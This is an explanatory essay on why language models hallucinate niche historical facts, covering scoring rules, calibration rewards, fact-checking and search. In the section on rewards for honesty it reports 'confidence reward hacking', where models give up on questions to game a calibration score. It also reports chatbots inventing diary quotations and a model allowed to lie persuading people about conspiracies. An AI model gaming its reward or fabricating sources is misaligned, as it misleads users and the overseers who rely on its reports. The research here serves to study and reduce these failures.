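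Ordinary fine-tuning data contain far fewer new facts than the data in these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below where it had started and 7.4 points below the best level that any version reached. Normal example answers seem to have a real but small effect, at least on the loss of known facts.

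### Why right-or-wrong marking favours a guess

Suppose a test asks when a real but obscure strike began, and the model's best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. The test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right, even if the model is picking a random date for someone's birthday.

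Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but it may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty for an error. The expected score for answering is

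p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L to t ÷ (1 − t). The table applies this to the guess with a 20 percent chance.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
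| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

The first version of the paper, from 2025, gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 0.75. This is a slip, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 0.67. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives the correct penalty of 3.

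Some human exams penalize wrong answers in this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to include the rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

They argue that tests cause hallucination because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, which would favour models that guess. This is plausible, but they report no case in which a developer changed its tests and its models then abstained more often. They do show that a right-or-wrong score can rank a model below one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. It answered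 almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

### How models divide wrong answers from unanswered ones

In a further experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025 and then added a simple check. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they didn't agree. The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and missing answers, calculated from the published scores. Rounding may put them off by about a point.

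| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Unanswered with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question. When it did not have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half the questions it did not get right. GPT-5's accuracy is 12 points higher than Opus's, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts Opus slightly ahead, with a net score of 7 to GPT-5's 5.

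The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score under every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, they told the models always to answer and used the second attempt to choose the better of two guesses.

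Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. A student can state a similar rule by adding to her question that a wrong answer is worse than no answer. But the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no check, all four had negative scores, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

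Developers have replaced these models, and the figures for later ones are patchier. The website Live in the Future reports that when GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet, 57 percent, on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, but was wrong nearly nine times out of ten on questions beyond its knowledge. If that rate applies to the 43 percent of questions it did not get right, it answered about 38 percent of all questions wrongly and declined about 5 percent. These second-hand figures would put GPT-5.5 close to GPT-5, although the two tests use different questions. Newer models have not moved steadily towards abstention either, since Mythos 5.1 declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did.

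### Whether reasoning training makes it worse

Training in reasoning often uses the same marking as its reward, giving 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an honest "I don't know" gets the same zero as a made-up wrong answer. They cite several studies in which reasoning models hallucinate more or are worse calibrated than the models they started from, including the paper on AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer.

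Their own figures are more mixed. They trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On such questions, its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy shrank from 53 to 37 percentage points. On six other tests, which are closer to the case of an obscure strike, accuracy hardly changed and the gap grew from 40 to 46 points. As with arithmetic after preference training, calibration improved where the model got more answers right.

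After this training, the model was also no better than chance at stating higher confidence in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

Reasoning training doesn't determine how often a model abstains. All four models in the SimpleQA experiment were reasoning models, yet the share of questions each left unanswered ranged from 1 to 33 percent. In PhantomBench, reasoning models hallucinated more than the other models, but the reward that training gives for an unfounded answer probably matters more than the reasoning itself.

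### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and states its confidence in it, q, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts of rain. A right answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

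Now take the guess with a 20 percent chance of being right. If the model states 20 percent confidence, it earns 0.36 when it is right and −0.04 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.04. If it states 90 percent, the average is −0.45. More generally, if p is the true chance of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p, and it is then p². The rule therefore rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly and for choosing the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. An answer with a 20 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.04, compared with about 0.02 for one with a 15 percent chance.

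The reward still doesn't favour abstention. If the answer key counts "I don't know" as wrong, a model that gives that answer can earn at most 0, by stating zero confidence, so even the weakest guess does slightly better. But the guess now comes with a warning, such as "1893, with 20 percent confidence", and the developer could build a chat program that withholds any answer below a chosen confidence level.

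RLCR is closely connected to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model answers if its stated confidence is above a threshold t, abstains otherwise, and loses t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. If t is chosen at random with probability proportional to 1 − t, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Training with RLCR therefore resembles training on many exams with different penalties.

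Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

| Measure | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| Gap, trained task | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
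| Gap, six other tests | 40 | 46 | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the task it trained for, with almost no loss of accuracy. A small gap can be misleading because a model can achieve one by stating its overall accuracy on the test as its confidence in every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. But RLCR also made stated confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after right-or-wrong training.

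The other tests are more relevant to niche claims because they include SimpleQA and another set of trivia questions. The gap on those tests was 21 points, which is half the base model's gap but still large. The training task also supplied ten paragraphs, or eight after the researchers removed two, and part of the uncertainty came from the missing paragraphs. Noticing that a needed paragraph is missing may be easier than noticing that one never learned when a strike began.

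In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unrelated tests fell sharply. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned before.

### When a reward for honesty makes a model give up

The balance between the two parts of the RLCR reward matters. Suppose a developer doubles the squared error, hoping for even better calibration. The most that a model can then expect from an honest answer is

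p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half. For the guess with a 20 percent chance of being right, it is −0.12. The model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0.

Tan and colleagues trained small models with this reward and several others. In one task, the model got a question with some of its source passages removed, so that the hardest questions lacked the most relevant material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

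| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with the squared error doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

With the doubled error, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hardest questions. Some replies in these experiments were just "Unknown", with a stated confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, because the model trades correct answers for a better calibration score. They prove that RLCR's original reward gives no incentive to do this.

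Whether it is a fault depends on the purpose. A historian might welcome a model that says "Unknown" when its best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. Under the doubled error, the model should answer only when it is at least 50 percent confident. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should say so or offer a guess with very low confidence.

On a set of difficult mathematics problems, however, the same reward led the model to give up almost completely. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero, compared with 39 to 53 percent under right-or-wrong marking. A likely reason is that most of its answers had less than an even chance of being right early in training. Giving up then earned more reward than trying, and a model that never tries has no correct answers to learn from. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the doubled error made hardly any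 difference.

Even rewards that pass Tan and colleagues' mathematical test can reduce accuracy. They write that accuracy was largely similar across those rewards, but one, a hybrid that punishes overconfidence especially severely, cut accuracy on the easier of the difficult mathematics problems from 53 to 33 percent. Right-or-wrong marking left the models most overconfident, as theory predicts. The experiments used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

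### Refusing what the model knows

When a model abstains, it sometimes withholds an answer that would have been right. In the SimpleQA experiment, the check for agreement removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5, along with about 7 correct ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Someone writing a footnote would probably accept losing those correct answers to avoid the wrong ones, but someone writing a quiz might not.

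A cautious model may withhold correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 left about 33 percent of the questions unanswered when no scoring rule was stated. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent. If the whole gain came from questions it had declined, about 27 percent of the withheld answers were right. Declining was still the better choice under a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

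Overall scores don't show which historical subjects lose answers when models become more cautious. Models abstain more on subjects that few texts mention, so making them more cautious overall will mostly remove answers about obscure people and events. Some of those answers are wrong, but others are the only lead a researcher would have got.

If a model states its confidence, the user can see that an answer is doubtful and decide whether to pursue it, which avoids part of the difficulty. Humphries could have used "Rohan-Chabot, 40 percent" as a reason to look for the journal. But this only works if the percentage is close to how often the model is right, and in the tests outside RLCR's training task it was still off by an average of 21 points.

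### Rewards that need an answer key

Every reward in these experiments requires a known correct answer. Short factual questions, mathematics problems and questions about supplied paragraphs have one, but there may be no answer key for a question such as which day a clerk signed an uncatalogued letter. Developers who want calibrated answers to such questions have to train the model on other questions and hope that the calibration carries over. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that it partly does.

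Answers about invented events are easier to grade, because the right response is always to express doubt and nobody has to search an archive to check it. A developer could generate thousands of invented names like Dock Hill and reward the model for not supplying a date. But models respond to invented names much as they do to rare real ones, so this training alone might teach them to doubt every obscure strike. The developer would also need to include real strikes that few texts mention, with answers from people who have seen the records.

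Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can distort the confidence a model learns to state. In niche history, such mistakes would often mark correct answers wrong, because an answer key compiled from the standard literature omits what only a few specialists have found. A key based on the literature Humphries knew might have marked "Rohan-Chabot" wrong, and RLCR would then have taught the model to state less confidence in the correct answer.

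## Checking claims against sources

A rater who has the right page can judge a claim about a strike without knowing any labour history, but finding that page is hard. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired three professional checkers to look for evidence on 1,913 claims from language models' answers. Two more people then judged 50 of the claims using the passages the checkers had chosen, and all the verdicts agreed in 94 percent of cases. But for 29 percent of the full set, the checkers had found nothing that settled the claim.

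### From an answer to single claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40 percent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore broke each biography into short statements, each with one piece of information, and had people compare these with Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

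Later checkers automate the work. *FactAlign* (2024) follows the design of FActScore and SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. A program splits the answer into statements, writes a search query for each, retrieves relevant text and uses a language model to judge whether the text supports the statement.

When an answer is split into claims, each claim must be specific enough to search for. In the invented account of Dock Hill, "Harding brought in replacement workers" is too vague. The checker needs something like "In 1893 Thomas Harding, the owner of the Dock Hill mine, brought in replacement workers during a strike." Niwa and colleagues had a language model rewrite claims this way, replacing pronouns, restoring missing dates and causes, and stating each claim's assumptions. For Dock Hill, this adds the claim that a strike took place there, which the account never makes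 separately.

Niwa and colleagues' software then turned each claim into keywords and kept up to ten search results from a list of 1,397 approved web domains, such as those of ministries, universities and newspapers. The checkers marked each claim as supported, refuted or unsettled. If only one of the three checkers found evidence, that evidence determined the verdict.

A chat program can use the verdicts to revise a reply before the user sees it, by deleting refuted claims and hedging unsettled ones. In training, a developer can show the verdicts to a rater or convert them directly into a reward.

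The conversion can go wrong if it treats "not supported" as "false". *FactAlign* has only the labels "supported" and "not supported". In Niwa and colleagues' results, 49 percent of the claims were supported, 13 percent were refuted and 29 percent were unsettled. The rest were opinions or other statements that nobody could check. Labeling both the refuted and unsettled claims "not supported" would create a group in which more than two-thirds had not been shown to be false.

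A score based on the share of supported statements also rewards a model for saying less, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. And it gives every statement equal weight, so a statement that the Dock Hill strike happened would count no more than a statement of how many men walked out.

### What checking costs

Human checking is fairly cheap when the evidence is in one place. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per statement. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), annotators received $2 per paragraph. The paragraphs averaged 21 statements and took three to five minutes each, or 9 to 14 seconds per statement.

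Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 checking each claim, or $85 for an average answer, partly because three people judged each claim. They left out PDF files because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. Doctoral theses are usually PDFs, so a check like this might have missed the footnote that led Astra to Rohan-Chabot.

Automated checking costs far less. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE cost 49 cents and took 28 minutes per answer. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to roughly 4,000 open questions. Checking two answers to each question would cost about $680,000 at Niwa and colleagues' prices and about $4,000 with SAFE.

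### How accurate automated checkers are

Min and colleagues' automated version of FActScore gave whole models scores within 2 percent of the human ones. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements can cancel out in these scores, so the individual verdicts may be less accurate than that. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compares individual verdicts on 786 statements from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of human checkers on 84 percent, and a newer checker called BAFE agreed on 89 percent. BAFE made one search per statement, while SAFE made five, and the paper suggests that extra results can distract the model that gives the verdict. The same paper introduces BAFE, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

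Niwa and colleagues used a harder test. Its 85 questions came from misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, and eight of them were about culture and history. Given the page that the human checkers had relied on, GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 74 percent of claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 75 percent. Two much smaller open models also reached 74 percent.

The form of the evidence made a large difference. The scores in the table weight the three verdicts equally. A perfect checker would score 1, and random guessing about 0.31.

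| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The page the checkers used | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The exact passage they quoted | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Even the ten-page condition was easier than real checking, because the software had already run the search and made sure the excerpts included the decisive passage. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 was right on 67 percent of the direct claims and 77 percent of the supplementary ones. An automated checker may therefore be least reliable on the direct answer, which is the most important claim to check.

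### Giving raters help

A developer can also have people judge claims themselves and give them information to help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested several kinds of help on 80 online workers. Each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Without help, participants were right 59 percent of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73 percent, and a short explanation from ChatGPT, which had received the same passages, raised it to 74 percent. Participants with the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those with the passages.

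The explanation gave a verdict and the reasons for it, as a written critique by a second model would. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows the percentage of participants' judgments that were correct, separately for those claims and for the rest.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 61 | 49 |
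| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanation with citations, and the passages | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, participants did worse than those who had no help. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. Both reasons would apply to a rater reading about an obscure strike.

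These figures give a rough idea of when critiques are worth using. If participants' accuracy in each column stayed the same, explanations would help raters more than passages only if the model was right more than about 70 percent of the time. If it was right less than 35 percent of the time, raters would do better with no help than with explanations. A model's accuracy on niche claims could easily fall below 70 percent, and perhaps below 35.

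Adding citations and the passages to a wrong explanation raised participants' accuracy from 35 to 43 percent, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Participants also took 2.7 minutes per claim, which removed the time saving. Those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation mostly relied on the passages. A quotation helps only if the rater can compare it with the original. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were misled by invented statistics, could have made that comparison.

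Si and colleagues liken ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim to a debate with one turn on each side. Seeing both arguments protected participants from ChatGPT's errors but made them less accurate on claims where its single explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Participants had no passages to check in this condition, so they had to decide which assertion sounded better.

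In a longer debate, the opponent could ask for the exact line in Wikipedia. That would work for Torre, whose record is easy to look up. For Dock Hill, one side could invent a newspaper report and the other could only reply that it had found none. Si and colleagues did not test longer debates, and they used a 2023 version of ChatGPT with only 16 people in each condition.

A model can persuade people whether or not its claims are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative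 when it promoted the theory. Preference training on such ratings would reward the false argument.

The same experiments give some reason for optimism. Arguing against a theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. But the participants heard one side at a time and were not acting as fact-checkers, so the results don't show how well raters would judge a debate.

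### Using a model as the rater

A developer can replace the human rater with a second language model, but that model may be missing the same facts as the first, as the two Claude models in Alansari and Luqman's test seemed to be. Both models have also learned what strikes are usually like, so if an account is probable enough for the first model to generate, the second will probably rate it as plausible.

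A model checking a claim can also treat a fluent answer as evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave models the passage that settled each claim, then repeated the test with the original question and full answer added. They told the models to use this context only to work out what the claim referred to. LLM-jp-4, an open model, marked 54 percent of claims as supported without the context and 93 percent with it. All four open models showed a strong bias toward marking claims as supported when given the context, while the verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less.

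A model that compares two answers for preference training normally reads both in full, so it could have this bias. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the checker one claim at a time, without the rest of the answer. Using a model from another developer may also help.

Search addresses the shared gaps more directly. In Si and colleagues' study, Wikipedia passages raised the accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts from 59.5 to 78 percent. But accuracy was only 68 percent when the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. A model may also write a poor query. If it searches for "miners' strike 1893 militia" instead of "Dock Hill", it will find real strikes that resemble the invented one.

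### Search and historical questions

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced HistBench, a set of 414 questions from historians and research assistants. The questions draw on sources in 29 languages, and many require the model to read a manuscript or identify an image. One question is how a man named Johan Pattukqua was connected with the Native American leader who conveyed land in an early eighteenth-century New England deed. The researchers removed questions that more than two existing models could answer without the source materials.

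They also built HistAgent, which gives a model tools such as handwriting recognition, translation and reverse image search. Its literature tool searches Google Books and Google Scholar before the general web, and returns exact quotations with source details. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | One attempt | Best of two attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with web search | 18.6 | – |
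| Open Deep Research, using GPT-4o | 20.3 | 25.1 |
| HistAgent, using GPT-4o | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| o4-mini-high with web search | 30.7 | – |
| o3 with web search | 32.4 | – |

The 2026 conference version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* gives a slightly higher figure of 28.5 percent for HistAgent's first attempt. Every system could search the web, so the results compare ways of searching and don't measure how much search adds to a model's memory. Historical tools clearly helped GPT-4o.

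Qiu and colleagues write that HistAgent matches or outperforms o3, but this is true only when HistAgent gets two attempts and o3 gets one. A user who receives two different answers still has to work out which is right. Developers have since released much stronger models. Astra's identification of Rohan-Chabot suggests that these models can search more deeply, but one success does not show how often they do.

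Search seems to help more reliably with invented names. Jung and Gonen report that recent versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before answering, and that this helps them abstain in many cases, probably because the search finds no matches. They give no figures for this and doubt that search solves the problem. A search for a rare but real subject may return a few matches, and the model may still hallucinate an answer. Searches in languages other than English may find too little, so models would abstain on things that exist. Some organisations cannot allow a model to search at all, for privacy or security reasons.

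An early result supports their first doubt. Perplexity's chatbot, which used a search engine, scored 71.5 percent in Min and colleagues' test of biographies, compared with 58.3 percent for ChatGPT without search. But it scored only about half as high on the least-known people as on the best-known. Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, so a lack of online sources did not cause the chatbot's errors.

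### When the evidence is not online

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026), a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, describes an excerpt he teaches from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online, so no web search would find it. In the excerpt, dated 20 August 1944, she responds to newspaper reports about the Battle of Saipan. She was attending school and working in an aeroplane factory in the Japanese countryside at the time, and had no part in the battle.

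Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had said about Saipan. Gemini Pro said she was a typist for a company on the island and described her experience of the battle. ChatGPT invented direct quotations. When he asked for sources, both added to their stories. DeepSeek said it had no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary. Sand cautions that such a small test can't support general conclusions about the three chatbots.

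DeepSeek's answer was correct because it described what was publicly known. If it had said the diary did not exist, it would have been wrong. A claim-by-claim check is also limited to what is publicly known. A web search would find no support for either the false claim that Setsuko worked as a typist on Saipan or the true claim that she worked in an aeroplane factory.

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a strike really happened, and let s be the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the strike happened becomes

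p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps)

Suppose the chance that a claimed strike happened is 50 percent before the search. If the search would find a real strike 99 percent of the time, as it might for a national coal strike, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If the only record is likely to be a letter in an uncatalogued box, the search might find a real strike 10 percent of the time, and finding nothing lowers the chance only to 47 percent. A checker can estimate s, the probability that the search would find a real strike, by searching the same databases for other small strikes that appear in printed histories.

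Min and colleagues' examples show how checkers can read too much into what a source omits. Checkers rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. Those omissions are fairly strong evidence, since such pages usually list an actress's films or a film's cast. Checkers also rejected a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, because his page didn't mention any donations. That omission is much weaker evidence, because encyclopedias leave out most people's donations.

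In another case, a checker rejected the true statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on Arbore did not mention the job, but its page on the newspaper did.

The same difficulty is greater with archives. The Red Cross can recognise an invented catalogue number because it assigns the real ones, but a catalogue entry for a box of letters may not name every person or event mentioned in them. Many collections are not online, and errors in automatic text recognition can stop a search from finding a name in a digitised newspaper.

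### When web pages repeat a false claim

A search can also make a false claim look supported. A Gemini Pro response to Sand gave the opening words of Setsuko's diary as "Now begins our cave life". The phrase comes from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, and popular accounts of the battle have quoted it widely online. A checker who searched for the phrase alone would find many matches and might mark the claim as supported, even though none of those pages supports the claim that Setsuko wrote it.

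Several pages can also depend on one mistaken source. Min and colleagues examined a Wikipedia article that stated that the film *Kick* had won its director several awards for a first film, although a table in the same article correctly listed only one. The false sentence cited a news report that did not support it. Any website that copied the sentence would add a matching search result but no new evidence.

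This problem is older than the web. A *Time* journalist wrote a sensational account of civilian suicides on Saipan, and Japanese newspapers exaggerated it. Setsuko, a schoolgirl in Japan, read the reports and dramatised the story further in her diary. Someone who counted the magazine, the newspapers and the diary as three independent sources would be counting much the same story three times. The diary is good evidence of what Setsuko read and felt, but not of what happened on Saipan.

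Chatbots can start a similar chain. If a student publishes the invented account of Dock Hill on a website and other sites copy it, a later search will find several pages with the same mine owner's name and number of strikers. The checker should look for a record from the time, such as a newspaper report or a union's minutes, and treat pages that share an origin as one source.

Niwa and colleagues' list of approved domains would exclude many unreliable pages. But the list covers whole domains, so it can't separate a good article from a bad one in the same newspaper. It also leaves out blogs, and a local historian's blog might be the only online account of a real strike. The researchers also excluded two fact-checking sites because a ready-made verdict would have spoiled their test, but an ordinary user has no reason to avoid those sites.

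### Checking the Dock Hill strike

Suppose a checker receives the invented account of Dock Hill. A thorough search might find Jung and Gonen's paper, which lists Dock Hill among the names they invented and would be almost conclusive. Most names that a chatbot invents aren't on any such list, so suppose the search misses the paper. The table shows what the search might find instead.

| Claim | What the search might find | Verdict |
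| --- | --- | --- |
| Miners went on strike at Dock Hill | No match for the name | Unsettled |
| The strike began in March 1893 | Other strikes in that year | Unsettled |
| Thomas Harding owned the mine | Several men of that name, none connected with Dock Hill | Unsettled |
| He cut wages by 10 percent | Similar cuts at other mines | Unsettled |
| About 400 men walked out | Strikes of a similar size | Unsettled |
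| Harding brought in replacement workers | Replacement workers at other mines | Unsettled |
| The governor sent the militia | Militia at other strikes | Unsettled |
| The strike lasted eleven weeks | Nothing relevant | Unsettled |
| The company recognised the union | Agreements at other companies | Unsettled |

The checker should start with the first claim, because the others depend on it. If a program checks each claim separately and drops the name "Dock Hill" when it splits up the account, it could mark the claim about the militia as supported by a page about a different strike. If it made the same mistake with the wage cut and the replacement workers, the account would score three out of nine even though none of it was true.

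Nine unsettled verdicts are a good reason for a rater to prefer a reply that admits the claims are unconfirmed, and for the chat model to withdraw the account, though they do not prove that the strike never happened. If the student asked for any strike in which miners won recognition, the model should offer a documented one and cite a source she can check.

If she had asked why the Dock Hill strike failed, a reply that the reasons are unrecorded would still imply that the strike happened. The model should state where it searched and what the search could have missed. An honest answer would be: "I found no record of a miners' strike at Dock Hill in the web pages and digitised newspapers I searched. It may not have happened, or the records may not be online, so I can't tell you why it failed. Where did you come across the name?"
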